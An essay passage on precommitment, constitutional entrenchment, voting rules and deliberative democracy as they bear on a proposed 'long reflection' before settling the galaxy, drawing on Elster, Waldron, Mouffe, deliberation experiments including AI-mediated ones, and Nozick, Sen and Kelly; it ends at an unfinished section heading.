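In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs them to free him. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). By Elster's definition, as given in Verbeek (2007), a person precommits by doing something now that removes some of her later options. Elster thought that people always choose what they prefer at the time, so Ulysses needed the rope to get home because resolving to ignore the song wouldn't have been enough.

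A ban on settlement fits this definition because it would leave people in the year 5000 with fewer options in the hope of leaving later people with more.

Elster later doubted that constitutions are a kind of self-binding. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he took up a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip that people in politics try to bind others, never themselves. The framers of a constitution may be a majority binding a minority, or one generation binding the next. Elster also pointed out that everyone who might enforce a constitution belongs to the society it is supposed to restrain, whereas Ulysses could rely on sailors who could not hear the Sirens.

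Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know whether to trust the Ulysses who ordered them to tie him up or the Ulysses who begs to be freed. In Homer this is easy, because the goddess Circe has warned Ulysses about the Sirens. It would be much harder in a long reflection. The founders would know less about what is valuable than the people they had bound, because the purpose of the wait is to let later people think for longer. If most people in the year 8000 wanted to end it, the officials enforcing the ban would have to guess whether those people had learned something or had given in to impatience or rivalry.

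### Rules that make decisions possible

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, the political theorist Stephen Holmes (1988) defended inherited constitutions on different grounds. He asked why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over people alive now, and answered that some constraints give people abilities they would otherwise lack, as the rules of grammar let them say things to each other. If citizens had to agree on who may vote and how to count the votes before every decision, they would never get to the decision.

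St. John's review of Holmes's 1995 book *Passions and Constraint*, also titled *Passions and Constraint*, stresses that Holmes defends limits on the majority because democracy works better with them, whereas many liberals defend them by appealing to individual rights.

Holmes's argument is convincing for rules that people need in order to decide anything at all. A ban on settlement isn't one of these, because people can debate the good life without it. A defender could reply, as with Popper's exception to majority rule, that the ban protects the debate from anyone who would end it by acting first. That is a fair use of Holmes, but it only justifies restraints on acts that would end the debate. It doesn't justify holding back a new medicine or a larger population just because the effects might be hard to undo.

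### Ely's referee

The American legal scholar John Hart Ely proposed a way for judges to protect democracy without imposing their own values. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), he compared a good judge to a referee, who intervenes when one side is cheating, not because the wrong side is winning. He thought courts should step in mainly when people in power block the ways others could replace them, or when a majority mistreats a minority out of prejudice. He mocked judges who went further, imagining a court that strikes down a law because its members prefer Rawls to Nozick, six to three.

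Alabama's legislative districts were a good case for a court to act as referee. By the early 1960s the state hadn't redrawn them for 60 years, and some state senators represented about 41 times as many people as others. The legislators who could have redrawn the districts owed their seats to the old ones. In 1964 the Supreme Court required districts of roughly equal population but left voters to choose their representatives.

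Laurence Tribe, another legal scholar, objected that judges can't apply a theory like Ely's without making the value judgements it was meant to spare them. Burglars, for example, are a minority that legislators are hostile to. A judge who protects religious minorities but not burglars has already decided that burglary is wrong and worship isn't.

A referee for the long reflection would have the same trouble. Suppose a religious community keeps its children away from outside arguments. The referee could see this as a way of life the reflection ought to include, or as a corruption of the inquiry. Rules about fair debate wouldn't settle which, because people who disagree about faith and autonomy also disagree about what makes a debate fair.

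### Waldron's objection

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks it is a mistake to compare disagreement to a loss of self-control. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he imagines a woman, Bridget, who wavers between religious faith and doubt. She decides firmly for faith, locks up her theology books, gives a friend the key and tells the friend never to return it. A few weeks later her doubts come back and she asks for the key. A friend who keeps a drunk man's car keys protects him from a decision he is in no state to make, but Bridget is thinking clearly, so a friend who refuses her is taking one side of her argument with herself. Waldron thinks that people who entrench their view of rights treat later opponents as if they were drunk, when those opponents have only reached a different conclusion.

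The long reflection would at least leave Bridget's library open. But if she read everything in it and concluded that people should settle the galaxy, the founders' rule would still stop her from going.

Waldron gives Ely much the same answer. People disagree about the voting age, campaign spending and proportional representation just as they disagree about abortion, so he sees no reason to give judges the final word on procedure either. Voters can decide such questions themselves, as New Zealanders did in 1993 when they voted to replace their electoral system. Judges also settle their disagreements by voting, but only nine people have a vote on the US Supreme Court.

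Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, limits his argument to societies with democratic institutions and courts in good working order, a general commitment to rights, and lasting disagreement about what those rights are. According to Hutchinson (2008), in *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron finds the arguments about which institution reaches better outcomes inconclusive, and rests his case on the fairness of letting citizens and their representatives decide.

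Alabama in 1960 failed the first condition, and so does the world as a whole, which has no elected legislature. Waldron's argument therefore supports a simple worldwide majority less than it seems to. It also depends on the losers being able to try again, which they couldn't do after a vote to launch the ships. Still, Waldron is right that the founders of a long reflection couldn't present their voting rules as common ground, because how many votes Nigeria or Luxembourg should have is as controversial as most questions in ethics.

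### Laws that no vote can change

Schwartzberg, in *Democracy and Legal Change* (2007), argues that changing the law is a valuable part of democracy, and that lawmakers have often made laws unamendable for strategic or even unjust reasons. Lawmakers are fallible, so they need to be able to correct even the laws they feel surest about. In a review of the book, Brettschneider (2008) explains that Schwartzberg is criticizing laws that neither an ordinary majority nor a supermajority can revise. Some of the same objections apply to a rule that is merely hard to change, but people can still repeal it.

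Article V of the US Constitution sets a procedure for amendments but also limits what they can change. It normally allows an amendment if two thirds of both houses of Congress propose it and three quarters of the states ratify it. (States can also call for a convention to propose amendments.) But it ruled out any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. It also provides, with no end date, that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent.

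Both provisions look procedural, since they only limit what amendments people may make and when. But the first protected slave traders from even the largest majority for 20 years. *Constitutional precommitment* (2009) argues that a person whose community systematically violates her rights is subject to other people's rule rather than a partner in self-government. By that standard, the enslaved were not among the people who bound themselves in 1787.

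The second provision favours whatever voters in small states want. The framers fixed the rule, but the advantage it gives those voters grows as state populations diverge. In 1790 Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware. In 2020 California had nearly 70 times as many as Wyoming, and each had two senators.

A much worse case nearly occurred in 1861, when Congress, hoping to prevent a civil war, approved an amendment that would have forbidden any later amendment allowing Congress to interfere with slavery in the states. A few states ratified it, but the war halted the effort. If enough states had ratified it, it would have become the Thirteenth Amendment, in place of the one that abolished slavery four years later. This is a strong example for Schwartzberg because the people who wanted to make the rule permanent believed they were saving the country.

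### The German eternity clause

Article 79(3) of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, adopted in 1949, is probably the best counterexample. It forbids amendments that affect certain basic principles, including human dignity and democracy, because fallible lawmakers can also vote away the means of correcting their mistakes. The Reichstag did this in 1933, when it gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament. The measure passed with the two-thirds majority required for constitutional change, after the Nazis had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies.

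But the clause also protects the division of Germany into states and their participation in making federal law. Democracy doesn't require federalism, since France and Sweden are democracies without it. The Western powers occupying Germany had insisted on a federal constitution, partly to prevent a strong central government. Under the clause, a German majority today may not lawfully adopt a unitary system like France's.

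Somebody also has to decide what the protected principles mean. In 1970 Germany's Constitutional Court considered an amendment that let the authorities tap telephones without informing the people affected. Five judges thought it compatible with the eternity clause and three did not. Judges can therefore change an unamendable rule in practice by how they interpret it.

Unamendable constitutional provisions have become much more common. Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, reports that they appeared in 17% of the constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those enacted between 1945 and 1988, and 53% of those enacted between 1989 and 2013. Courts in several countries, including India, Turkey and Brazil, can strike down amendments that violate protected principles.

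These figures don't show that the provisions work. Roznai (2014) notes that most of them protect other parts of a constitution but not themselves. In practice, legislators can therefore repeal the protection first and then change whatever it protected. According to the historian Thucydides, the Athenians did this with a reserve of 1,000 talents of silver. In 431 BC they set it aside for use only if an enemy fleet attacked the city, with death as the penalty for proposing any other use. In 412, when an important ally revolted, they repealed the penalty and spent the money on ships.

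Roznai also tries to explain how a people can limit its own power to amend. He compares the puzzle to asking whether an all-powerful being could bind itself. He answers that the people hold an original power to make constitutions and delegate a lesser power to the bodies that amend them. The people can limit that delegated power, just as a client can instruct a lawyer, and they remain free to make a new constitution. A settlement ban could likewise bind governments without binding humanity.

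That removes the logical puzzle, but people generally use the original power through revolution or after a regime has collapsed. France's constitution of 1791 allowed no amendments for ten years, and the monarchy it established fell within a year. Under a settlement ban, the equivalent of a revolution might be an unauthorised launch, which is what the founders would most want to prevent.

### A constitution for humanity

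In *The Precipice*, Ord compared the first two phases of his strategy to designing a constitution for humanity. Reaching existential security would be like writing the protection of humanity's potential into that constitution, and the long reflection would fill in the directions and limits for the future. Ord (2022) develops the comparison in *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?*, an essay for the United Nations Development Programme. He cites national constitutions as proof that institutional constraints can last for hundreds of years, and says that their designers also provide ways to adjust them when circumstances change. He admits that countries would have to give up some sovereignty and don't yet support doing so. The website that reposted part of the essay, as *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, replies that the necessary trust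 would have to grow upwards from communities, because political elites can't be expected to create it.

In passages from the book's notes that MichaelA quotes, Ord considers the principle that humanity should lock in nothing except a commitment to minimise lock-in. He then suggests softer methods, such as delaying dangerous choices or requiring a large supermajority for them. He would apply these methods even to humanity's deliberate extinction, in case people one day had good reason to think it was for the best. He therefore does not want an eternity clause, and Schwartzberg's objection to irrevocable law mostly does not apply to his proposal.

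The comparison is less helpful to Ord on neutrality. Not everyone could accept a rule to protect humanity's potential, because Ord counts a permanent failure to achieve most of that potential as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. People who want humanity to live modestly on Earth for as long as the planet lasts would see that outcome as a success, but a constitution written in Ord's terms would be designed to prevent it. The second phase is even less purely procedural, because it limits how the future may unfold, and such limits are outcomes.

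### How the wait would end

Ord's test of sufficient confidence isn't yet a rule for ending the wait, because somebody has to determine when humanity has passed it. Suppose the world consists of 20 blocs, each with one vote, that decide independently whether to end the reflection. If it is time to stop, each bloc has a 90% chance of voting to do so. If it is too early, each has a 40% chance. The chance that the wait ends is then as follows.

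| Votes needed to end the wait | Time is ripe (0.9 each) | Too early (0.4 each) |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 12% | about 1 in 90 million |
| 15 of 20 | 99% | 0.2% |
| 11 of 20 | over 99.99% | 13% |

If 20 blocs each independently have a 90% chance of agreeing to stop, the chance that all of them agree is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. Requiring unanimity therefore almost rules out a premature end, but the wait would usually continue even when nearly everyone was ready to stop. For an even chance of stopping, each bloc would have to be about 97% likely to agree. Later votes might not help, because the same bloc could refuse every time or demand something in return for its consent. Robin Hanson has also warned about such vetoes.

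Requiring unanimity may not even be safe. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, any of the 13 states could block an amendment. In 1782 Rhode Island blocked one that would have let Congress tax imports, and in 1786 New York blocked a later version. The framers of the present constitution then ignored the rule and declared that nine ratifications would be enough. *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* argues that when voters' preferences keep moving in one direction, entrenched law eventually becomes as unstable as ordinary law, and less popular. If a settlement ban collapsed in that way, there might be no agreed rules for what came next.

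A simple majority risks the opposite mistake, stopping too early. The chance of this is 13% in a single vote, but if the blocs voted ten times under the same conditions, the chance that at least one vote would end the wait is about 74%, and one such vote could be final. When one kind of error is much worse than the other, it makes sense to require more than a majority, just as criminal courts require strong proof because jailing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one.

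The three-quarters rule does well in both columns, which supports Ord's suggestion of a large supermajority. But it does well partly because the blocs decide independently. If they all followed the same powerful neighbour, every rule in the table would end the wait 90% of the time when the moment was right and 40% of the time when it wasn't. The founders would also have to define the 20 blocs, and the history of the Senate suggests that any division would look strange after a few centuries, let alone a hundred centuries.

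A sunset clause would end the wait on a fixed date unless people voted to extend it, as Jefferson wanted for all laws. It would protect people from a ban that no longer served its purpose, but the founders would have to choose the date before anyone knew how the inquiry was going. People would also have a reason to prepare before the date, as they would before each vote in Jefferson's scheme. Article V's protection of the slave trade was a sunset clause, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. South Carolina had reopened its trade in 1803, and traders brought in roughly 40,000 captives before the ban. Similarly, a bloc that expected its rivals to leave for the stars as soon as the wait ended might well try to leave earlier.

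The choice of default can affect the outcome more than the voters' opinions do. Suppose again that each bloc has a 40% chance of wanting to stop and a 60% chance of wanting to continue, and that changing the default takes 15 votes. If the wait continues by default, it ends 0.2% of the time. If it lapses by default, it ends about 87% of the time, because 15 blocs would seldom agree to extend it. Only the default differs between the two cases, so founders who chose it would have largely decided the outcome, even if they claimed to be fixing only the procedure.

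## Consensus or conflict in democratic deliberation (1989 to today)

Voting rules count the opinions people already hold, but deliberative democrats think a decision gets its legitimacy mainly from the discussion before the vote, when people give each other reasons and listen to the answers. No other theory of democracy is closer in spirit to the long reflection, though some of its requirements are hard to combine with a discussion that is supposed to finish.

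### Free agreement among equals

The philosopher Joshua Cohen gave the best-known statement of the ideal in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989). He held that a decision is legitimate if and only if free and equal people could agree to it by reasoning together. Fabienne Peter's *Deliberative Democracy* quotes his description of a society that meets this standard, in which citizens justify the terms of their association to one another by public argument and regard their basic institutions as legitimate to the extent that these make room for it.

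Cohen wrote "could", so he didn't require everyone actually to agree. He thought that even under ideal conditions people might fail to find reasons that convinced them all, and would then have to vote.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas reached a similar test by asking what people take for granted when they argue in good faith. He held that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Chantal Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, who is a critic of this view, sets out the rules of such a discussion as Habermas's follower Seyla Benhabib gives them:

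- Everyone has the same chance to speak, ask questions and open a debate.
- Anyone may challenge the choice of topic.
- Anyone may challenge the rules themselves and the way people apply them.

The group also must not exclude anyone who can show that a proposed rule would affect them. Habermas knew that no real discussion meets these conditions, and used them as a standard for judging real discussions.

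The long reflection can't easily meet this test because most of the people affected by a decision about the galaxy don't exist yet. A longer discussion would include more of them, which a defender could call a reason to wait. But if the future is as large as Ord thinks, nearly all of them will be born after the discussion ends, however long it lasts.

### A discussion that has to stop

Habermas accepted majority votes as a pause in a discussion that continues afterwards. His view, like Waldron's argument, depends on the losers being able to try again, and he observed that people therefore doubt the legitimacy of majority decisions with irreversible consequences. On his theory, humanity would need something close to real agreement before launching the ships, or would have to choose steps it could reverse.

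People also couldn't leave it to experts to reach agreement for them. In *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, Cristina Lafont explains that the ideal of self-rule requires a law to be both good for the people and decided by them. If a council correctly worked out the best future, and everyone else accepted it because the council had been right before, the decision might be good for the people, but they would hardly have made it themselves.

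Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) discusses a further condition that Cohen saw for deliberation. People will submit to argument only if they expect to live with the result, so a deliberation has to limit their ability to walk away. A firm that can move its investments abroad at almost no cost is unlikely to take a discussion of labour standards seriously. A group with a settlement ship ready to launch would be in the same position. On this view, a ban on leaving helps make the deliberation serious. But Otsuka thinks people consent to a government only if they have somewhere else to go, so the ban would also make the deliberation less voluntary. The founders would have to decide whether seriousness or voluntariness mattered more.

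### Dryzek and meta-consensus

Cohen was thinking of citizens of a single state, whose legislature can act on their conclusions. The political theorist John Dryzek extended the idea to the whole world, which has no legislature. He starts from "discourses", meaning shared ways of making sense of a subject. In the discourse of sustainable development, for example, economic growth and environmental protection can support each other. In a rival discourse, the earth has fixed limits and growth is the problem. Governments, companies and campaigners coordinate around such ideas without being ordered to. Dryzek thinks world politics becomes more democratic when many people can challenge the prevailing discourses in public and governments respond to the debate.

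This suits Ord's idea of a public conversation, since it needs no world parliament. It also makes the numbers manageable, because there are far fewer discourses than people. But Dryzek describes a contest that goes on indefinitely and that nobody can declare over. A later generation may revive a discourse that has lost ground to another.

Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed in 2006 that such a contest could aim at meta-consensus, which is agreement about what is in dispute. For example, a sheep farmer and a conservationist might agree that livelihoods and wolves both matter, and accept the same estimates of how many sheep the wolves kill. They might also agree that the options are culling, fencing and compensation, but still disagree about which to choose.

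Researchers have tried to measure something like this. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, describes the Deliberative Reason Index, which researchers have used on 19 citizens' assemblies and similar groups. Participants rate a few dozen statements about the issue and rank the policies on offer. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate how closely the two sets of ratings match and how closely the two rankings match, each as a correlation between −1 and 1. The index is then

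1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

If the farmer and the conservationist have a correlation of −0.5 on the statements and −0.4 on the policies, they score 0.8, although they mostly disagree on both. Two neighbours with correlations of 0.6 and −0.2 score −0.6, because they share most of their reasons but tend to disagree on the policies.

A long reflection could aim at meta-consensus even if Rawls was right that disagreement will last. Humanity would then have a valuable agreed list of the possible futures and what would be lost in each, but it would still have to choose from the list or let different groups choose differently. People would also first have to agree on which values the list should take into account, and Lincoln, for example, would not have accepted the slaveholder's interest in his property as one more legitimate concern.

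### Mouffe on power and exclusion

Mouffe argues, against deliberative democrats, that every consensus leaves someone out. Habermas treated the obstacles to an ideal discussion as practical ones, such as people's inability to set aside their own interests. Mouffe thinks the ideal itself is the problem. People form a "we" by contrast with a "them", and their standards for a good argument already belong to a particular way of life, so no discussion could be held on terms that suited everybody, however much time and goodwill people had. She thinks a supposedly rational consensus is a temporary result of some group having the power to set the terms. She also criticizes Rawls and Habermas for ignoring passions and group loyalties, which are much of what brings people into politics.

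Her alternative is agonistic democracy, which gives permanent conflict a peaceful form. P2P Foundation's *Chantal Mouffe on Deliberative Democracy and Agonistic Pluralism* explains that the aim is for people to treat their opponents as adversaries with a right to fight for their ideas, and no longer as enemies to destroy. Adversaries are committed to liberty and equality but disagree about what these mean. They can compromise for a time but can't settle the conflict by reasoning.

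Mouffe would probably object most to the ending of the long reflection. Centuries of open argument about the future would fit her view of politics. But if somebody then announced that humanity had agreed, she would see a victory for one side, made worse because the winners could tell the losers that reason was against them. In later work she also argues for a world with several centres of power, partly because a single global order would leave its opponents no legitimate way to resist.

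Knops (2012) replies that Mouffe contradicts herself, because she uses rational argument to defend the universal claim that rational consensus is impossible, and because her own model assumes agreement on basic principles. The first objection isn't very damaging, since someone can argue that people will never all agree without expecting to convince everybody. The second is more serious. If adversaries must share a commitment to liberty and equality, then Mouffe's model also requires a consensus, and it excludes people who reject equality.

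She accepts that democracies have to exclude some people's demands, but wants citizens to admit that this is a political choice and keep arguing about it. Her disagreement with Dryzek is therefore smaller than it looks, since both want people to share some common ground while they continue to disagree. She still objects to putting any boundary beyond challenge. This objection counts against any irreversible plan for the galaxy, even one that nearly everybody supports when it begins.

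### Who gets a hearing

Lynn Sanders opened *Against Deliberation* (1997) by admitting that opposing deliberation seems irrational. She worried that deliberation requires a mutual respect it can't create. She cited research on American juries, in which men talked more than women and were more likely to become forepersons. A juror whom the others don't take seriously won't persuade them, however good her argument.

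Iris Marion Young made the related point that a calm, orderly style of arguing from general principles is learned, mostly at school and university, and that those who have learned it tend to mistake it for reason itself. As Scudder (2015) summarizes them, Sanders and Young both conclude that a rule allowing only rational argument isn't neutral, because it favours people who already have power over those who speak with emotion or use rhetoric. Formal equality may not solve this. Lupia and Norton (2017), in *Inequality is Always in the Room*, argue that deliberation has limited power to make decisions legitimate, even where the procedure appears to treat everyone as equals.

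Young wanted to make room for storytelling and rhetoric, and Sanders for testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to speak for the common good. Dryzek accepted most of this, as long as speakers coerce no one and connect their own case to a more general point. So this objection, unlike Mouffe's, is mostly a case for a better kind of deliberation.

That requirement is harder to meet when the deliberation includes everyone. If each of MacAskill's ten billion people spoke to all the others for one minute, they would need about 19,000 years, and nobody born in the meantime would have had a turn. Software could summarize ten billion written submissions, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators don't reduce the work for participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. Most people would depend on somebody else to speak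 for them. The most likely volunteers are people who write well, have free time and enjoy abstract argument, and moral philosophy is a nearly pure example of the style Young had in mind.

A long wait would help groups without a public voice in one way, because they often need generations to find one. But a deadline would hurt any group that had not found its voice by then. If the American debate over the vote had closed for good in 1850, two years after the Seneca Falls convention called for women's suffrage, women could not have won the vote in 1920.

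### Whether talking brings people closer

Mouffe and the deliberative democrats disagree partly about whether deliberation reduces disagreement. Researchers can test this, and the answer depends on what kind of disagreement they measure.

Suppose humanity has to choose between staying on Earth, settling a few nearby stars and settling the galaxy, and that it divides into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
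|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earth | A few stars | Galaxy |
| 2 | A few stars | Galaxy | Earth |
| 3 | Galaxy | Earth | A few stars |

A majority prefers Earth to a few stars, a majority prefers a few stars to the galaxy, and a majority prefers the galaxy to Earth. Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore make any of the three win. Condorcet discovered this paradox. It disappears if everyone sees the options as lying on one line, from less settlement to more, and likes each option less the further it is from their favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Group 3 breaks this pattern because it wants all or nothing, and so ranks a few stars last. If its members came to prefer a few stars to Earth, a few stars would beat both alternatives, even though the three groups would still have different first choices.

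In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues looked for this effect in nine Deliberative Polls. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of people answers a survey, receives balanced briefing papers, spends a weekend talking in moderated small groups and questioning experts, and then answers the same survey again. The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity in Texas, an airport in New Haven, the British monarchy and an Australian republic. The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line, which is two thirds in the table above.

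That share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. It rose by 14 points on issues that had received little public attention, but didn't rise on the three that people had already argued about a great deal, such as the monarchy. Agreement on the best option increased for only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. List and colleagues wrote that as people came to disagree more, they also agreed more "about what they are disagreeing about".

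This is good evidence for a form of meta-consensus, but it gives little support to the hope that discussion brings people to the same answer. The participants were also mostly choosing policies. They came closest to discussing values when they ranked goals for the Texas electricity companies, such as low cost and a clean environment, and there the share rose by 12 points. The old disputes of moral philosophy are more like the debate over the monarchy, because people have been arguing about both for a long time. Even on such long-debated issues, however, the better-informed half of participants moved 8 points closer to a single line, while the other half moved 11 points further away.

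People who deliberate only with those who share their views can end up further from those who don't. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 citizens of Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Residents of Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, met in separate groups. On all three issues the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Members of each group came to agree more with one another, and the gap between the cities widened.

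This was a small study, and it didn't test mixed groups. Still, it suggests a risk in dividing the long reflection among partly separate communities. The network simulations supported this division because it preserves variety, but the communities might stay different by becoming more extreme.

Mixed groups do better, at least for a while. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, analysed an experiment that brought more than 500 American voters together for a weekend. According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), participants were more likely to moderate their political attitudes in the short run but ultimately returned to their old views.

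### The Habermas Machine and what followed

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could do a mediator's job. Their system, the Habermas Machine, worked with small groups, usually of five. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, a second predicted how each person would rank them, and the system returned the winner of this simulated election. Participants then wrote criticisms, and the system revised the statement.

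The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They also came to agree more with each other, which is the more relevant result. The researchers measured group agreement as the difference between the percentage on one side of an issue and the percentage on the other, so a group that splits three to two scores 20 and a group that splits four to one scores 60. On average the score rose by about eight points, as if one person had changed sides in one of every five groups. In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change.

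The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier asylum rules rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

Later writers have mostly asked what kind of agreement this was. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, because Habermas didn't think deliberation should be organized around reaching consensus. Flechtner argues that the 2024 experiments can't show whether participants took in each other's reasons or the machine found wording that nobody minded. This seems right about the statements, but it doesn't explain the changes in participants' own positions, which the researchers measured separately.

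Flechtner also reports how language models deliberated with each other. The study covers 1,980 runs, each with five AI agents, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, and compares them with survey answers from 407 people who took part in those assemblies. The models were about as respectful as people and justified their views about as well. But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their scores on the Deliberative Reason Index rose by only 0.03 on average, compared with 0.10 for the people. On some contested ethical topics, such as a policy on begging in Uppsala, Sweden, the models' scores fell.

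The models also started with only about a third of the people's variety of opinion, and discussion slightly increased the models' variety. Giving the agents different personas, based on clusters of real participants, made their opinions more varied than the people's but didn't improve their scores. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among those tested, so the exact figures may be out of date. The result still matters for MacAskill's suggestion that AI systems could do much of the thinking. If a thousand copies of similar models agreed about the good life, that might show only that they had started with similar views.

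The same study's results for human participants may be the most direct evidence on whether deliberation reduces disagreement. The average distance between two participants' survey answers fell by about 6%, from 18.8 to 17.6.

### From hours to centuries

Even if discussion narrows the spread of opinion, people would go on having new experiences and inventing new ideas, which could widen it again. If each century of discussion reduced the spread by 6% and nothing increased it, only 0.2% of the original spread would be left after 10,000 years. If new experiences and ideas added back just 2% of the original spread each century, it would level off at about a third of where it began. Nobody has measured how much they would add, and a weekend experiment can't measure it.

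Short studies may understate what centuries of deliberation could achieve. They follow the same people over a weekend, whereas large moral changes often happen as older people die and younger ones grow up with different assumptions. Hardly anyone who deliberated for an hour in 1750 would have given up a belief in slavery. Short studies may also overstate what centuries could achieve, because they rely on trained moderators, balanced briefings and willing participants, all of which would be hard to maintain for 400 generations.

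The experiments are more useful for designing a long deliberation than for predicting where it would end. They suggest mixing people who disagree and giving them a mediator and good information. They also suggest that deliberation is more likely to clarify a dispute than to settle it.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how American patients, doctors and campaigners argued about how to decide who should get a donated kidney, and whether the existing rules were unfair to the old or ignored medical urgency. The 20-year process ended in a formula that weighs ten variables, so nobody had to prove that one of them was the true measure of who deserves a kidney, and officials can still change the weights.

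## Improving society without a known endpoint (2009 to 2021)

The people who rewrote the American kidney rules did not need to agree on what a perfectly fair system would be. Several philosophers think whole societies can improve in the same way. If they are right, humanity may not need the final answer Ord hopes to reach. But a society that accepts only small, obvious improvements can get stuck well short of what it could achieve.

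### Nozick's framework for utopia

Robert Nozick defended an early version of this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He listed many people, including Moses, Elizabeth Taylor, Gandhi and Frank Sinatra, and asked readers to describe the one society that would be best for all of them. He didn't believe such a society existed. He instead proposed a framework in which anyone may found, join or leave a community, but nobody may force an ideal on anyone else. The communities themselves can be strict. For example, a commune may refuse to let its members opt out of sharing their income, as long as they are free to leave.

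Nozick contrasted two ways of looking for a good society. People who use a "design device" work out the best society and then build it. People who use a "filter device" start with many candidates and discard the failures. In Nozick's framework the residents do the filtering, by leaving communities they dislike or changing them a little. This takes less knowledge, because people can tell that a community is bad even if they can't describe a perfect one. Nozick imagined cavemen sitting together to work out the best possible society for all time, and asked whether the reasons for smiling at them don't also apply to people today.

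He thought filtering was the best method even if a single society would suit everybody. He insisted that people had to try ideas out, and that simulating them on a computer was not enough. By this standard, a long reflection that chose the best future by argument before building it would be a design device on the largest possible scale.

Nozick also ruled out compulsory waiting periods for people who want to found a community, if the purpose is to protect them from their own bad decisions. The long reflection is a long waiting period, but meant mainly to protect other people. Nozick did allow a central authority to stop communities from invading one another, and admitted that he had nothing new to say about how to control that authority.

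In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader points out that people may stay in a community because leaving is too hard, not because they think it is the best one. Suppose a woman rates her own community at 60 and another at 75, but moving would be as bad for her as losing 20 points. She will stay, and anyone who judges communities by whether people leave will wrongly conclude that hers suits her best. Moving between star systems would be far harder, since a colonist who disliked her colony might not live long enough to reach another. Nozick's filter would therefore work much better on Earth than across the galaxy.

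### Comparing two options without a perfect one

Nozick's residents compare the communities they know about without needing a theory of the ideal community. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made a similar claim about justice in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), where he criticized theories, such as Rawls's, that begin by describing perfectly just institutions.

Sen argued that such a description is unnecessary. Someone can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is higher than both (openDemocracy). Sen saw "something deeply odd" in thinking that every comparison needs a supreme alternative (quoted in La Vie des idées). In an earlier lecture with the same title as the book, Sen (2008) praised his friend Mahbub ul Haq, a Pakistani economist who fought poverty and argued against the arms race in South Asia without ever theorizing about justice.

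Sen also thought that a description of perfect justice wouldn't be enough to rank the imperfect options. Someone who prefers red wine to white may still prefer white to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is more like red.

A blog post on Crooked Timber, *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), replies that some comparisons are too hard to make without ideal principles. One example is a policy that would make society more just in the long run by sacrificing one generation for later ones. This is a fair point about hard cases, but Sen could accept the need for a principle for weighing one generation against another without also needing a description of a perfect society.

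Sen's approach counts against the view that humanity must find a final answer before it can make good decisions. It doesn't clearly count against the long reflection itself. Launching settlement ships now and waiting another century are both feasible, and someone could rank waiting higher without any idea of which future is best.

### Kelly's protopia

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who helped found *Wired* magazine, proposed an aim for people who don't believe in perfect societies. He coined the word "protopia" for it in *Protopia*, a post on his blog The Technium. According to Eklof (2024), Kelly published the post on 19 May 2011 in reply to critics who kept calling him a utopian for his optimism.

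Kelly wrote that he had never come across a utopia he would want to live in. A protopia is a society that is better today than it was yesterday, though perhaps only a little. It is hard to picture because it has as many new problems as new benefits. On Edge, Kelly says he still expects progress because new technology gives people a choice between the problems and solutions it produces, and he thinks that choice tips the balance very slightly towards the good. He adds that even a 1% gain each year can be very powerful when it compounds.

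At that rate a society would be 2.7 times as good after a century and about 21,000 times as good after 1,000 years. It is hard to say what the second figure would mean. The calculation also assumes that another 1% improvement is always available, which is the assumption Gerald Gaus's work gives most reason to doubt.

### Gaus's rugged landscape

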